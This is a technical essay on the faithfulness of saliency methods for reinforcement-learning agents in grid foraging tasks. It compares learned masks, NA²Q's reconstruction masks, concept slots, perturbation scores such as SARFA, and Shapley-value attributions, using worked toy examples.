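Agents F and T each have a single best mask because each uses a single cell. Suppose instead that an agent's value for moving up is half the level of the highest-level food anywhere above it, and that two of the cells above it hold level-2 items. Keeping either item preserves the output exactly, and both masks incur the same penalty. Training will converge to one of them, and the map will show one item as bright and the other as dark, even though the agent is equally sensitive to both.

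A dark cell in a learned mask means that the policy could do without that cell, given the cells the mask kept, though the policy may still use it. Retraining the decoder from different random starting weights takes little compute and can reveal cases where either of two items would be enough to preserve the action, but several runs may happen to keep the same item.

### When zero means empty

In the encoding that Motokawa and Sugawara used for objects collection, visible empty floor is 0 in every layer. Multiplying it by a mask number has no effect, so the size penalty darkens the floor for every policy. Because the method itself produces bright objects on a dark floor, a reader learns more about the agent by comparing one object's brightness with another's.

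As with attention maps, an empty cell that is dark in the mask can still matter to the agent. If an agent moves right to explore whenever it sees no food, the smallest mask for an empty view is black everywhere, although the move depends on the view being empty. Shi and colleagues had a similar problem in Tennis, where the relevant features are black and so have the value 0. They added a small number to every pixel before applying the mask.

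A masked object becomes an ordinary empty cell, so the policy receives a view of a different situation rather than the same view with some information withheld. Image researchers often have the opposite problem, because the fill can be too conspicuous. *VLA-Trace* (2026), which tests robot policies, notes that black fill can leave a silhouette of the object it covers.

Masking by multiplication works less well when the observation is a list than when it is a grid. For example, multiplying the food triplet (2, 4, 2) by zero gives (0, 0, 0), which means an item of level 0 in the bottom left corner, instead of the code for an absent item.

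### When the mask network makes the decision

A mask network takes the whole view as input, so its choice of which cells to keep can carry information that the kept cells lack. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this in image classification, using a method that trains a selector and a classifier together. The method recognised handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from one selected pixel per image. The selector encoded the digit in the pixel's position, and the classifier learned to decode it.

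SSINet's policy is frozen, so it cannot learn a new code from the masks, but it can respond to a mask's shape if earlier training made it sensitive to that shape. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) blacked out objects in photographs and gave the results to a frozen classifier. As a control, they cut each mask into four pieces and moved the pieces to opposite corners, which preserved the masked area but destroyed its outline. For objects with a distinctive outline, such as sunglasses, the comparison showed that the classifier was using the shape of the blacked-out region.

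The choice of cells can also hide the reason for an action without any such outline. Consider an agent C of level 1 that sees a level-2 item above it, a level-1 item to its right and a level-1 teammate to its left. When C sees both items, it goes for the level-2 item if a teammate is in view and for the level-1 item if not. When it sees only one item, it goes for that one. Here C moves up, and a mask that keeps only the upper item preserves that move. Without the teammate, C moves right, and a mask that keeps only the right-hand item preserves that move. The teammate's presence determines which way C moves, but neither mask shows this, because the mask network has already used the teammate's cell to select which item to keep.

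Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) define this fault in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. They call an explanation "encoding" if knowing which inputs it selected helps to predict the outcome even after one knows the values of those inputs. Here, knowing that the upper item is level 2 isn't enough to predict C's move with certainty, but also knowing that the mask network selected that item is.

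*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) proves that a selection leaks nothing if and only if its probability depends solely on the values it selects. A researcher can therefore test for the fault simply by holding the bright cells fixed, changing the dark ones and running the mask network again. For F, the food stays selected whatever happens to the teammate, but for C, removing the teammate moves the bright spot from one item to the other, which reveals the leak. The paper also proposes a remedy, SUWR, which uncovers inputs in rounds and bases each decision only on what it has already uncovered.

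Good scores don't rule out leakage because, as Jethani and colleagues point out, a model retrained on masked inputs can learn whatever code the masks contain. The Atari comparison above retrained its policies this way.

### VisionMask and other later masks

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024; published at IJCAI 2025) introduces VisionMask, the closest successor to SSINet. Like SSINet, VisionMask keeps the agent frozen, but it produces one mask for every possible action. Only the mask for the chosen action should lead the policy to that action. VisionMask replaces hidden pixels with the game's background instead of multiplying them by zero.

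It also requires the policy's action probabilities to be as even as possible when the policy sees only what the mask left out. This helps with two of the problems above. Where either of two food items is enough to make the agent move up, leaving one out of the mask would still give the policy a reason to move up when it sees only the left-out part, so training pushes the mask to include both. For agent C, the left-out part would contain the right-hand item, which would send C to the right. Adding that item to the mask without the teammate would also send C to the right, so the mask has to include all three.

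In six games and simulators, the policy chose the same action on the masked view as on the full view in 87.8% to 99.6% of test cases. The rate was 84.2% to 97.6% for an earlier learned mask for image classifiers, adapted for the comparison. In Super Mario Bros., raising the mask's target size from 10% to 40% of the image barely changed the rate (95.9% and 95.8%), so masks of very different sizes can preserve an action about equally well. Over 89% of 63 participants found the maps helpful, which is evidence that the maps make sense to people but not that they are faithful.

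In a small grid, the background is empty floor, so filling with background has the same problem as filling with zeros. Zuo and colleagues' size term can also cause trouble, because it penalises a mask whose average brightness is below the target as well as one above it. A target of 10% in a 5×5 view is 2.5 cells. Agent F needs only one, so a mask that meets the target must also brighten cells that F doesn't need.

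Other recent masks are part of the policy from the start, so they can't explain an existing policy. In *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, Pham (2025) trains a mask together with the agent on 57 Atari games. In *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) build the mask into the policy's attention weights, partly because a separate masking function may fail on views unlike those it was trained on. SSINet carries the same risk, including for its masks on unfamiliar Duckietown maps. *TransMASK* (2026) learns a single fixed mask for all inputs, because a mask that varies with the input gives irrelevant information another way into the policy. A fixed mask avoids this problem but can't follow food around a view.

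*RICE* (2024) uses the term "mask network" in a second sense, for a network that picks out important time steps rather than cells.

### When to train a mask

A learned mask suits a researcher who needs maps for many views, has access to the policy's weights and doesn't want to retrain the finished policy. Training the mask passes gradients through the policy, so seeing only its actions is not enough. SSINet's recipe takes about 47,000 updates with 50,000 recorded views, batches of 32 and 30 passes through the data. After that, each map takes one run of the mask network. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) instead tries 100 random masks at every time step for its robot policy and trains no mask network.

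Each new policy, and each teammate with different weights, needs its own mask network. Searching for a suitable α multiplies the amount of training, and researchers should publish masks for several values of α.

In a small grid, training may be unnecessary. If empty floor is 0 in every layer, masking an empty cell changes nothing, so a view with six occupied cells has only 2⁶ = 64 all-or-nothing masks to test. Running the policy on all 64 finds every smallest mask that preserves the action, including ties that a trained network would not show. The search would still omit C's teammate, so we still need to test what happens when the dark cells change.

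## The NA²Q mask and the claim that agents look at food

The masks that NA²Q produces for level-based foraging resemble SSINet's. They brighten small regions of an agent's 5×5 view, typically around food. Liu and colleagues cite Shi and colleagues for the usual interpretation, that a mask shows where an agent is "looking" to make a decision. But SSINet trains its mask to keep the agent's action unchanged, whereas NA²Q trains its mask to rebuild the agent's view, so the interpretation needs a separate justification for NA²Q.

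### Recurrent agents and a readable team value

Each NA²Q agent is a recurrent network with a hidden state of 64 numbers. It receives its current view and its previous action as input. All agents share the same weights.

The method differs from VDN and QMIX in how it combines the agents' values. It gives each agent and each pair of agents a separate term:

Q_tot = f₀(s) + Σ_i α_i f_i(Q_i) + Σ_{i<j} α_ij f_ij(Q_i, Q_j).

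Here s is the state of the whole board, each f_i or f_ij is a small network called a shape function, and each α is a credit. The shape functions have no negative weights, so a higher value for one agent never lowers the team value. Liu and colleagues stop at pairs because people can still plot a function of two values. They also plot the pair functions as heatmaps, but the axes are two agents' action values rather than grid cells.

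A softmax over all the terms produces the credits, so they are positive and sum to 1. The softmax's inputs depend on s and on a vector z, the "identity semantic", which summarises each agent's own history. Liu and colleagues add z because the board state influences both the credits and the team value, which can create a spurious association between them.

### From a history to a mask

A variational autoencoder produces both z and the mask. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and learns to rebuild the input from them. In the variational kind, the encoder outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution, and the network draws the few numbers from that distribution at random. For agent i with view o_i, NA²Q goes through four steps:

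1. The encoder reads the agent's history and outputs a mean and a spread, from which the network draws z_i.
2. The decoder turns z_i into one number for each entry of the view.
3. A sigmoid function turns these numbers into the mask M_i.
4. The mask multiplies the view, and the product M_i ⊙ o_i serves as the rebuilt view.

The autoencoder's loss is

L_G = Σ_i ‖o_i − M_i ⊙ o_i‖² + KL + Σ_i ‖M_i‖₁.

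The squared term grows as the masked view differs more from the real one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of z is from a standard normal distribution. Penalising it limits how much information z can carry. The last term is a brightness penalty like SSINet's, with its weight fixed at 1. Training minimises the ordinary learning loss for the team value plus 0.1 × L_G.

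This autoencoder is unusual because its decoder outputs only multipliers for the real view, whereas a decoder normally has to produce the input from the compressed numbers alone. A mask of all ones would therefore rebuild every view perfectly, even if z were pure noise. Only the brightness penalty makes the mask selective, and to satisfy it the decoder needs information about which entries are large, but not their exact values.

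The mask also plays no part in choosing actions or computing the team value. Each agent computes its action values from the whole, unmasked view, so replacing every mask with zeros after training would not change any move. The learning loss can shape the encoder, because z helps set the credits, but the decoder that produces the mask is trained only on the reconstruction term and the brightness penalty. The factor of 0.1 scales both terms equally, so it doesn't affect which mask is best for a given z.

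### The foraging experiment

Liu and colleagues trained NA²Q on two foraging tasks, one with four agents and two food items and one with three agents and three food items. Both use a 10×10 board and 5×5 views. Agents have levels up to 3, an episode lasts at most 50 steps, and each movement reduces the reward by 0.002. Training ran for about a million steps with five random seeds. NA²Q's returns were slightly higher than those of Qatten, which uses attention to assign credit, and about the same as those of two other strong methods. These returns support NA²Q as a way to train teams, but they aren't evidence for the masks because the agents don't use them.

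Liu and colleagues base the claim about food on a figure showing the agents' masks at step 4 of an episode. They find that agents pay more attention to food within their sight range and tend to cooperate when the food's level is higher than their own. In the figure's headings, agents 1 and 2 have individual credits of 0.02 and 0.03, while the pair has 0.10. Liu and colleagues take the pair's higher credit as a sign that the two agents have learned to cooperate in eating the food. Another figure shows the masks changing with the situation over an episode.

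The NA²Q paper also plots the mask values for the health of three allied units over one episode of a StarCraft battle. The values rose when a unit took damage, and they peaked in the order in which the enemy attacked the units. This is consistent with the mask tracking importance, because a wounded unit may need to retreat or get help.

The other piece of evidence is an ablation, a test of the method with one part removed. When Liu and colleagues computed the credits from the board state instead of z, the teams did slightly worse on three of the harder StarCraft maps. So z probably contains something useful for assigning credit during training. But the ablation doesn't test the mask directly, because z could help assign credit whatever mask the decoder produced from it. Liu and colleagues also checked whether the shape functions were stable across ten models with different random seeds (the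 standard deviation was 0.124), but they report no such check for the masks.

### Is 0.10 a high credit?

The pair's credit of 0.10 is several times that of either agent. As with attention weights, it should also be compared with the even share, because the softmax divides a total of 1 among all the terms. With four agents, there are four individual terms and six pairs, so the even share is 1/10 = 0.10 and the pair's credit is average. With three agents, there are three individual terms and three pairs, so the even share is 1/6 ≈ 0.17 and the pair's credit is below average.

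The three credits add up to 0.15, which leaves 0.85 for the remaining terms. That is an average of 0.12 across seven terms if the task in the figure has four agents, or 0.28 across three terms if it has three. In either case, the remaining terms have more credit on average than the pair said to show the cooperative skill.

A credit is also only one factor in an agent's contribution, because it multiplies the output of a shape function. A credit of 0.02 on an output of 10 adds 0.2 to the team value, while a credit of 0.10 on an output of 1 adds 0.1. The caption of the whole-episode figure calls the numbers in its headings contributions. If the headings at step 4 also show contributions, they need not sum to 1, and the comparison with an even share doesn't apply. In either case, the numbers don't show which cells influenced an agent's action.

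### Which mask does the loss favour?

Liu and colleagues don't work out what the best mask would be under their loss. The derivation that follows is not in their paper. It ignores the KL term and assumes that z gives the decoder everything it needs, so the decoder can choose the best mask number m for each entry o separately. One entry then adds

o²(1 − m)² + m

to the loss. Its slope in m is 1 − 2o²(1 − m), which is zero at

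m = 1 − 1/(2o²).

If o² is at most 1/2, this formula gives zero or less, and the best permitted value is m = 0. In the grid form of the observation, where each entry is a level or a zero, the results are:

| Entry | Best mask number | Rebuilt entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (empty) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 0.944 | 2.83 |

The formula depends on the size of the entry but not on the policy. Agents F and T see the same level-2 food and level-1 teammate, so they get the same mask, with 0.875 on the food and 0.5 on the teammate. The brightest cell is therefore correct for F but wrong for T, which ignores food. If the food had level 1 and the teammate level 3, the teammate would be brighter for both agents, and F's map would be wrong.

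The formula could also produce the pattern that Liu and colleagues describe for cooperation. Food that one agent cannot load alone has a higher level than that agent, so it has a larger number in the view and a brighter cell in the mask. The rules of the game require agents to cooperate to load such food. Bright food and cooperation would then occur together even if the mask had no connection to the agents' decisions.

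Rescaling the input makes the problem clearer. Programmers often divide a network's inputs by their maximum. Dividing the levels by 3 gives entries of 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and the best mask numbers become 0, 0 and 0.5, so food of levels 1 and 2 appears completely dark. But tripling the policy's input weights compensates for the division and leaves the agent's behavior exactly as before, so a faithful map could not change.

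In the list form, brightness would depend on position. A level-2 food item in the top right corner of the view is (4, 4, 2), and its three mask numbers add up to 2.81. The same item in the bottom left corner is (0, 0, 2), and its numbers add up to 0.875. An absent item is coded as (−1, −1, 0) and gets 1.0, because squaring removes the minus signs, so it would look brighter than the item in the bottom left corner. In the list that POSGGym uses, coordinates can go up to 10 and levels only up to 6, so the coordinates would often be the brightest entries.

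One could test the derivation empirically by adding a layer to the view with a decoy, a marker of size 3 in a random cell that no agent can load, collide with or profit from in any way. The formula gives this decoy a mask value of 0.944, the same as the most valuable food. Motokawa and Sugawara's attention map stayed dark on their ring of noise, so if NA²Q's mask were bright on the decoy, that would be strong evidence that the two kinds of map differ.

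### What the KL term and a blurred z change

In practice, z is noisy and the KL term makes detail expensive. A decoder that doesn't know an entry exactly has to choose a mask number that is best on average. The derivation still works if o² is replaced by its average over all the views that could have led to the same z:

m = 1 − 1/(2 · average of o²).

Suppose z narrows the position of a level-2 food item to two equally likely cells. The average of o² in each cell is then 2, so both get a mask number of 0.75, although one is empty. With four candidate cells, all four get 0.5, and with eight or more, the food disappears from the map. A single bright cell on the food therefore indicates that z encodes the food's position fairly precisely.

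The KL term probably strengthens the preference for large numbers. If the food is equally likely to be in any of the 24 cells around the agent, storing its exact position in z adds at least ln 24 ≈ 3.2 units of KL on average. Knowing the position lowers the other two terms of the loss by 0.25 for level-1 food, 3.06 for level-2 food and 8.03 for level-3 food. The autoencoder's own loss therefore does little to encourage storing the position of level-1 food but strongly encourages storing that of level-3 food, regardless of which food the agent can load.

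The StarCraft result does not fit this account. When a unit takes damage, its health entry shrinks, so the formula implies that its mask number should fall or stay at zero, but the mask number rose in the episode that Liu and colleagues plotted. The simple formula therefore does not fully describe NA²Q's trained masks, and the foraging masks may deviate from it too.

A bright entry in the StarCraft masks doesn't establish that the entry matters, because the decoder isn't trained to brighten entries according to their importance. If z contained the exact health values, a well-trained decoder would dim the health entries as those values fell. A mask number that rises as health falls suggests that z doesn't fully distinguish a damaged unit from situations in which that entry tends to be large, or that the decoder is some way from its optimum. Plotting the mask numbers against the entries themselves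 over many episodes would help to tell these possibilities apart, which a single episode can't do.

### The best defence: the mask shows what the agent has stored

A defender of NA²Q can accept all of this and claim only that the mask may show what the agent has taken in and remembered. The encoder computes z from the agent's history, and the team's learning loss influences z through the credits. A sharp bright spot on the food requires z to contain the food's position. Some of Liu and colleagues' wording supports this more modest claim, as when they describe the masks as a way to diagnose whether each agent "captures" relevant information.

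Whether the defence succeeds depends on the encoder's input. One line of the NA²Q pseudo-code computes the masks from the agent's new hidden state, but another gives the encoder the current view and the previous hidden state. If the encoder receives only the hidden state, any information it uses to make the masks must have been in the agent's memory. If it also receives the view directly, the masks can highlight food even when the agent's memory contains nothing about it.

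It also matters whether the reconstruction loss can change the agent's recurrent network. The paper presents the training as end-to-end, with one joint loss for all parameters, which suggests that it can. Many implementations nevertheless block gradients at some point, so that one loss can't interfere with another part of the network. The possible cases support different conclusions:

| The encoder reads | Reconstruction trains the agent's network | A sharp bright spot on the food shows that |
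|---|---|---|
| the view itself | yes or no | the encoder located the food; the agent's memory may not contain it |
| only the hidden state | yes | the agent's memory contains the food's position, perhaps only because reconstruction rewarded it |
| only the hidden state | no | the agent's memory contains the food's position without any reward for reconstruction |

Liu, Zhu and Chen (2023) built the published NA²Q code on PyMARL, a library of multi-agent learning methods. The code's README includes a command for running the four-agent foraging task, but no description of how the environment encodes a view or where gradients stop. Anyone interpreting an NA²Q mask should look for both in the source files first, because the encoding determines which entries can be bright, and where gradients stop determines which row of the table applies.

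### Why storage is not use

Even the last row of the table doesn't show that agents look at food to decide. Language model researchers have faced the same problem with probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal numbers. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks can encode linguistic properties even when the task they were trained for doesn't need them. In NA²Q, part of the loss rewards storing information about food, so the network may store it even if the agents don't use it to decide.

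A common safeguard for probes tests whether a probe succeeds merely because it can learn arbitrary labels. As *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) explains, Hewitt and Liang give the probe a control task in which every word type has a random label, and subtract its accuracy on that task from its accuracy on the real one. A large difference suggests that the probe does not succeed for that reason alone. But a probe can pass this check on a property that the network never uses.

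*Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes testing whether a network uses a property by removing that property from the network's internal numbers and measuring how its behaviour changes. To remove the property, one trains a linear classifier to read it, deletes the directions the classifier relies on, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than guessing. In the paper's experiments, how well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the task.

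The same test would work on a foraging agent. One would remove the food's position from the hidden state, recompute the action values and compare them with the originals. Removing the same number of random directions would provide a baseline, since any damage to the hidden state might change the values. F should lose its preference for moving up. T should still prefer moving left, even if the reconstruction loss made it store the food's position just as precisely as F.

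Information about the food should be removed from the hidden state, not from z. NA²Q uses z only for credits and masks, so removing the food from z would not change any action, even for an agent that depends entirely on food. It is simpler to move the food in the view and leave the network unchanged, which also tests the claim in the form people usually state it.

### From masks to concepts

Later methods by overlapping groups of authors have moved away from the mask. In *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) keep nearly the same credit formula but train the summary vector to predict the agent's best action while retaining as little else as possible from the agent's hidden state. This is closer to what a claim about decisions needs, because for F the vector should retain what the food implies for the next move, and for T what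 the teammate implies.

With this change, a map may not show which cells caused the agent's action. A vector that predicts the action can consist of little more than the action itself. "Up" is enough to predict that F moves up, but it doesn't identify the cell that made F do so. The vector can also encode something that predicts the action without causing it. If teammates usually stand on the same side as food, the food's position predicts T's moves quite well, although T never uses it.

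In *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ge, Zhu and Chen (2025) compute the team value from a set of learned "concepts", each with a probability of being active, and let people override these probabilities after training. But the concepts are part of the network that combines the agents' values, and that network doesn't run when the agents act. According to the method's equations, overriding a concept changes the estimated team value but not the action each agent chooses in a given view.

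*Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) moves the concepts into the agents with a method called ELV. Each agent turns its hidden state into 16 concept slots. A slot has one vector for when its concept is present and another for when it is absent, and the network mixes them according to the estimated probability that the concept is present. The action values come only from a weighted sum of the slots, so ELV's concepts feed directly into the choice of action, unlike NA²Q's mask and z. The weights depend on the concepts of the whole team, so an agent's own view alone doesn't determine its action values.

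Sun and colleagues motivate the change mainly by suggesting that explanations at the level of the observation may not be the most natural ones for humans. They don't raise the problem that a reconstruction mask can be bright on things the agent ignores. ELV also still uses reconstruction to give its concepts meaning. A decoder has to rebuild the agent's view from the concepts, now producing the view itself rather than just multipliers for it. To label a slot, Sun and colleagues measure how strongly each feature of the rebuilt view responds to changes in that slot, then match features to slots. So a slot labelled "enemy 3" is one that helps rebuild the information about enemy 3. F and T could have slots with identical labels for food and teammates.

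ELV does have a test of use, which the NA²Q paper lacks. On a StarCraft map where the trained team won all of its games, Sun and colleagues forced one concept at a time to be absent and let the team play ten episodes. These are some of the results:

| Label of the concept forced to be absent | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Enemy 3 | 0.00 |
| The agent's own state | 0.00 |
| Movement direction | 0.10 |
| Enemy 1 | 0.10 |
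| Enemy 5 | 0.70 |
| Teammate 1 | 0.90 |
| Teammate 2 | 0.90 |

The team's play clearly depends on several of these slots. According to the decoder's responses, the two slots in the teammate rows carry information about teammates, but the team lost only one more game in ten when either was forced to be absent, which could easily be chance. An agent seems to store this information but hardly use it, although other slots may contain some of the same information and make up for the loss.

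The slot labels are less reliable than the win rates. Switching off the "enemy 3" slot removes everything in it, but the label names only the feature that the matching assigned to it. The total loss of performance therefore shows that the slot is essential, but not that the information about enemy 3 is what makes it so. Forcing a slot to stay present also lowered the win rate in most cases, to 0.20 for the "enemy 1" slot. Part of the effect may therefore come from holding a slot fixed when the rest of the network was trained with it varying.

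Sun and colleagues did follow the "enemy 1" slot through an episode. Its activation fell as the enemy moved away, recovered when the enemy came close, and dropped sharply when the enemy died. This makes the label more believable, but again it supports only the claim that the slot stores information about the enemy.

For foraging, Sun and colleagues report only the teams' rewards, including in a task with six agents and four food items where ELV did about equally well with sight 2, 4 and 8. They publish no concepts or interventions for foraging. A small experiment would involve finding the slot that the decoder uses to rebuild the food, forcing it to be absent, and recording the change in the agent's action values in views with and without food. This would give different results for F and T even if all their labels agreed.

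## Changing cells and measuring how the decision changes

Sun and colleagues tested their concepts by switching them off and watching the team play. The same kind of test works on the cells of the view and needs no concepts, attention layer or mask network. One deletes the food from its cell, runs the policy again and records how much its output changes. That change is the cell's perturbation score, and a perturbation map colours each cell by its score.

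The score directly measures what a faithful map should show. It can still mislead, because it depends on what replaces the contents of a deleted cell and on whether cells are changed one at a time or together.

### From one deletion to a map

A researcher with a trained policy and a 5×5 view proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the output to explain. It can be the value of the chosen action, the values of all actions, or the estimated future reward from the whole situation (the state value).
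2. Choose a replacement for a cell's contents, such as empty floor.
3. Put the replacement in one cell, leave the other cells and the hidden state as they were, and run the policy.
4. Turn the change in the output into a score, restore the cell and go on to the next one.

The usual score comes from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. They blurred a small patch of an Atari frame and took half the squared change in the policy's output. For a grid, the score of cell j is

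S_j = ½ Σ_a [Q(o, a) − Q(o_j, a)]²,

where o is the view, o_j is the same view with cell j replaced, and the sum runs over the actions. With empty floor as the replacement, the score separates the two test agents:

| Deleted cell | Score for agent F | Score for agent T |
|---|---|---|
| Food | ½ × 1² = 0.5 | 0 |
| Teammate | 0 | ½ × 1² = 0.5 |
| Any other | 0 | 0 |

Squaring the changes removes their sign, so the map can't show whether the food counted for or against moving up. The signed changes are worth publishing as well.

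Greydanus and colleagues computed the score from logits, the numbers that enter the final softmax, because these gave sharper maps than the probabilities did. F's action values are its logits. Mott and colleagues used the probabilities when they compared such maps with attention. With probabilities, deleting F's food would score only 0.034. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

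A separate map for the state value shows half the squared change in the value estimate, and it can look quite different from the policy map. In Breakout, the value map of one agent lit up at the far left of the brick wall when the agent began to tunnel there, while the policy map of a trained agent covered the ball and the paddle. Similarly, a teammate who makes success more likely could be bright in a value map without affecting the next move.

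In one experiment, they knew in advance what the maps should show. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame that revealed a strong player's move, and trained agents to copy that player. Control agents received random hints. The two kinds of agent looked the same in play, but in all three games the maps clearly differed and showed that the agents given real hints relied on them. Unlike DA3-X's ring of noise, which tested only whether useless cells stay dark, this experiment also tested whether useful cells light up.

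The perturbation changes only the current frame, so an agent with memory may still have stored what was there. When Greydanus and colleagues blurred an approaching ball in Pong, their agent barely reacted. They suggest that the ball's path was so predictable that the agent hardly needed to observe it. The low score shows that the agent could do without seeing the ball at that moment, but it may still have been using the ball's position from earlier frames.

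### Changes that concern other moves

Suppose F also adds the teammate's level to all four of its values, because a nearby partner improves its prospects whichever way it moves. Its value for moving up is now 2 and the others are 1. Adding the same number to every value leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Deleting the teammate lowers all four values by 1 and scores ½ × 4 = 2, while deleting the food still scores 0.5. The teammate's cell is therefore the brightest on the map, even though it has no effect on the move.

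Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, found the same fault in maps of chess programs, where removing the queen changes the value of nearly every move. Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), explains one chosen action â and combines two quantities. The first is the drop in that action's softmax probability,

Δp = P(o, â) − P(o_j, â).

The second measures whether the deletion disturbs the preferences among the other actions. SARFA leaves out â, applies the softmax to the remaining values before and after the deletion, and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the results. It then sets K = 1 / (1 + D), which is 1 if nothing changed among the other actions and approaches 0 if a great deal did. The score is the harmonic mean of the two quantities,

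S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp),

which is low if either of them is low.

For the modified F, deleting the teammate gives Δp = 0 and a score of 0. Deleting the food gives Δp = 0.225, K = 1 and a score of 0.37, so the map is right again. An earlier score by Iyer and colleagues, which measures the drop in the chosen action's value, would be 1 for both cells.

K matters less than Δp in a game with few moves. Suppose an agent values moving up at 1 because there is food above it, and would also value moving right at 1 if a teammate weren't in the way. Deleting the teammate raises Q(right) from 0 to 1, which scores 0.5 on the squared measure, the same as deleting the food. SARFA gives the teammate 0.196 and the food 0.37. Nearly all of this improvement comes from Δp, because K is 0.89 and the teammate would still score only 0.198 if K were 1. With three other moves that start out equally attractive, K cannot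 fall below 1 / (1 + ln 3) = 0.48. Chess positions have many more legal moves, so D can grow larger and K can fall further.

Whether the teammate should be dim depends on the question. Puri and colleagues want to explain what makes "up" attractive, and the teammate has no bearing on that. But it is the reason the agent went up and not right.

SARFA also depends on the scale of the action values. If F's value for moving up were 0.1, 1 or 10, the food's score would be 0.04, 0.37 or 0.86, although an agent that always takes its best move would act the same way in all three cases. This matters for teams trained with QMIX, where an agent's values have to rank its moves correctly but need not have any particular size. Deleting a cell that counts against the chosen move also makes Δp negative, which doesn't fit a score that is supposed to lie between 0 and 1.

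The evidence for SARFA comes mostly from tests with people. Forty chess players solved 72.4% of puzzles with its maps, 56.7% with no map and 40.8% with Greydanus-style maps. Three experts also marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA matched their choices better than earlier methods. The experts' choices are probably close to the pieces that affect a strong chess program's moves. But a foraging agent may have learned to use something no expert would mark, so agreement with experts would be weaker evidence for maps of that agent.

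### Two scenes that defeat single deletions

Suppose two food items lie above an agent, and Q(up) is 1 if either is present and 0 if neither is. Deleting one item leaves Q(up) at 1 because the other remains, so both cells score 0 and the map is black, even though the agent moves up only because of the food.

Now suppose that Q(up) is 1 when a food item and a teammate are both present and 0 otherwise, as could happen with food that takes two agents to load. Deleting either one lowers Q(up) by 1, so the two changes add up to 2, even though deleting both together lowers Q(up) by only 1.

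Puri and colleagues list this as a limitation of SARFA, because it scores each feature independently. A learned mask would at least keep one of the two food items in the first scene.

### Sharing the effect out with Shapley values

A way to divide a joint effect comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley asked in 1953 how players should split what they earn together. Here the players are the n cells of the view, and v(C) is the policy's output when only the cells in the set C keep their contents. Imagine starting with an empty view and restoring the cells one at a time in random order. A cell's Shapley value is the average change in output at the moment of its return:

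φ_j = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {j}) − v(C) ],

where the sum runs over all sets C that don't contain cell j. The factor in front is the share of orderings in which exactly the cells in C come before j.

With two players, each comes first half the time. In the two-food scene, restoring the first item raises Q(up) by 1 and restoring the second adds nothing, so each gets ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. In the scene with food and a teammate, restoring the first adds nothing and restoring the second adds 1, so each also gets 0.5.

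| Scene | Q(up) with both | Q(up) with one | Q(up) with neither | Drop from one deletion | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either food is enough | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 each | 0.5 each |
| Food and teammate both needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 each | 0.5 each |

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, state four conditions that only this division satisfies. The shares add up to the total effect. Two cells that always make the same difference get the same share. A cell that never makes a difference gets 0. And if an agent follows one policy some of the time and another the rest of the time, each cell's share is the average of its shares under the two policies, weighted by how often the agent follows each.

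The two scenes in the table have identical Shapley values, although the agent needs only one of the two foods in one scene and both the food and the teammate in the other. The scenes differ in the interaction, v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither), which is −1 for the two foods and +1 for the food and teammate. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) gives a similar example from language models that search for information. In one model, training only the part that does the reasoning added 0.1 points, but that part's Shapley value was 10.3 because the gains appeared only in combination with other parts. Papers that report Shapley values for two objects should also report the four outputs used to calculate them.

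Shapley values show the teammate's influence on agent C's decision, which a learned mask missed. C sees a level-2 item above, a level-1 item to the right and a teammate, and it moves up only because the teammate is there. Let v be 1 if C moves up and 0 otherwise, and assume that C doesn't move up when it sees no food. The upper item gets 5/6, the teammate 1/3 and the right-hand item −1/6, which add up to 1. The negative value is correct because the right-hand item can stop C from moving up. Deleting one object at a time would also have shown the teammate's influence here, but it would have given the right-hand item 0.

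### What the Shapley methods share out

"The effect" can mean several things for an agent that acts over many steps. Beechey and colleagues distinguish three, in a framework called SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning):

- Behaviour is the probability of an action in the current state.
- Outcome is the expected return, meaning the total future reward the agent can expect. To compute v(C), the agent acts on the cells in C whenever it is in this state and on full information everywhere else.
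- Prediction is an estimate of that return, made by the agent or by an observer. Hiding a cell changes the estimate but not the agent's actions.

Their noughts-and-crosses example shows how much the outcome map and the prediction map can differ. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws. In one position, it must block a line at once or lose. The outcome map highlights the opponent's two marks, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block. The prediction map is blank, because the estimate is a draw in every position and hiding a square doesn't change it.

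An outcome map can be blank at cells that a behaviour map highlights. For example, suppose a car follows a road sign at a junction where both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes. The sign determines the turn but has no effect on the return. The same would apply to a cue that a foraging agent used to choose between two equally good routes to its food. A claim about what an agent looks at to choose its move therefore needs a behaviour map.

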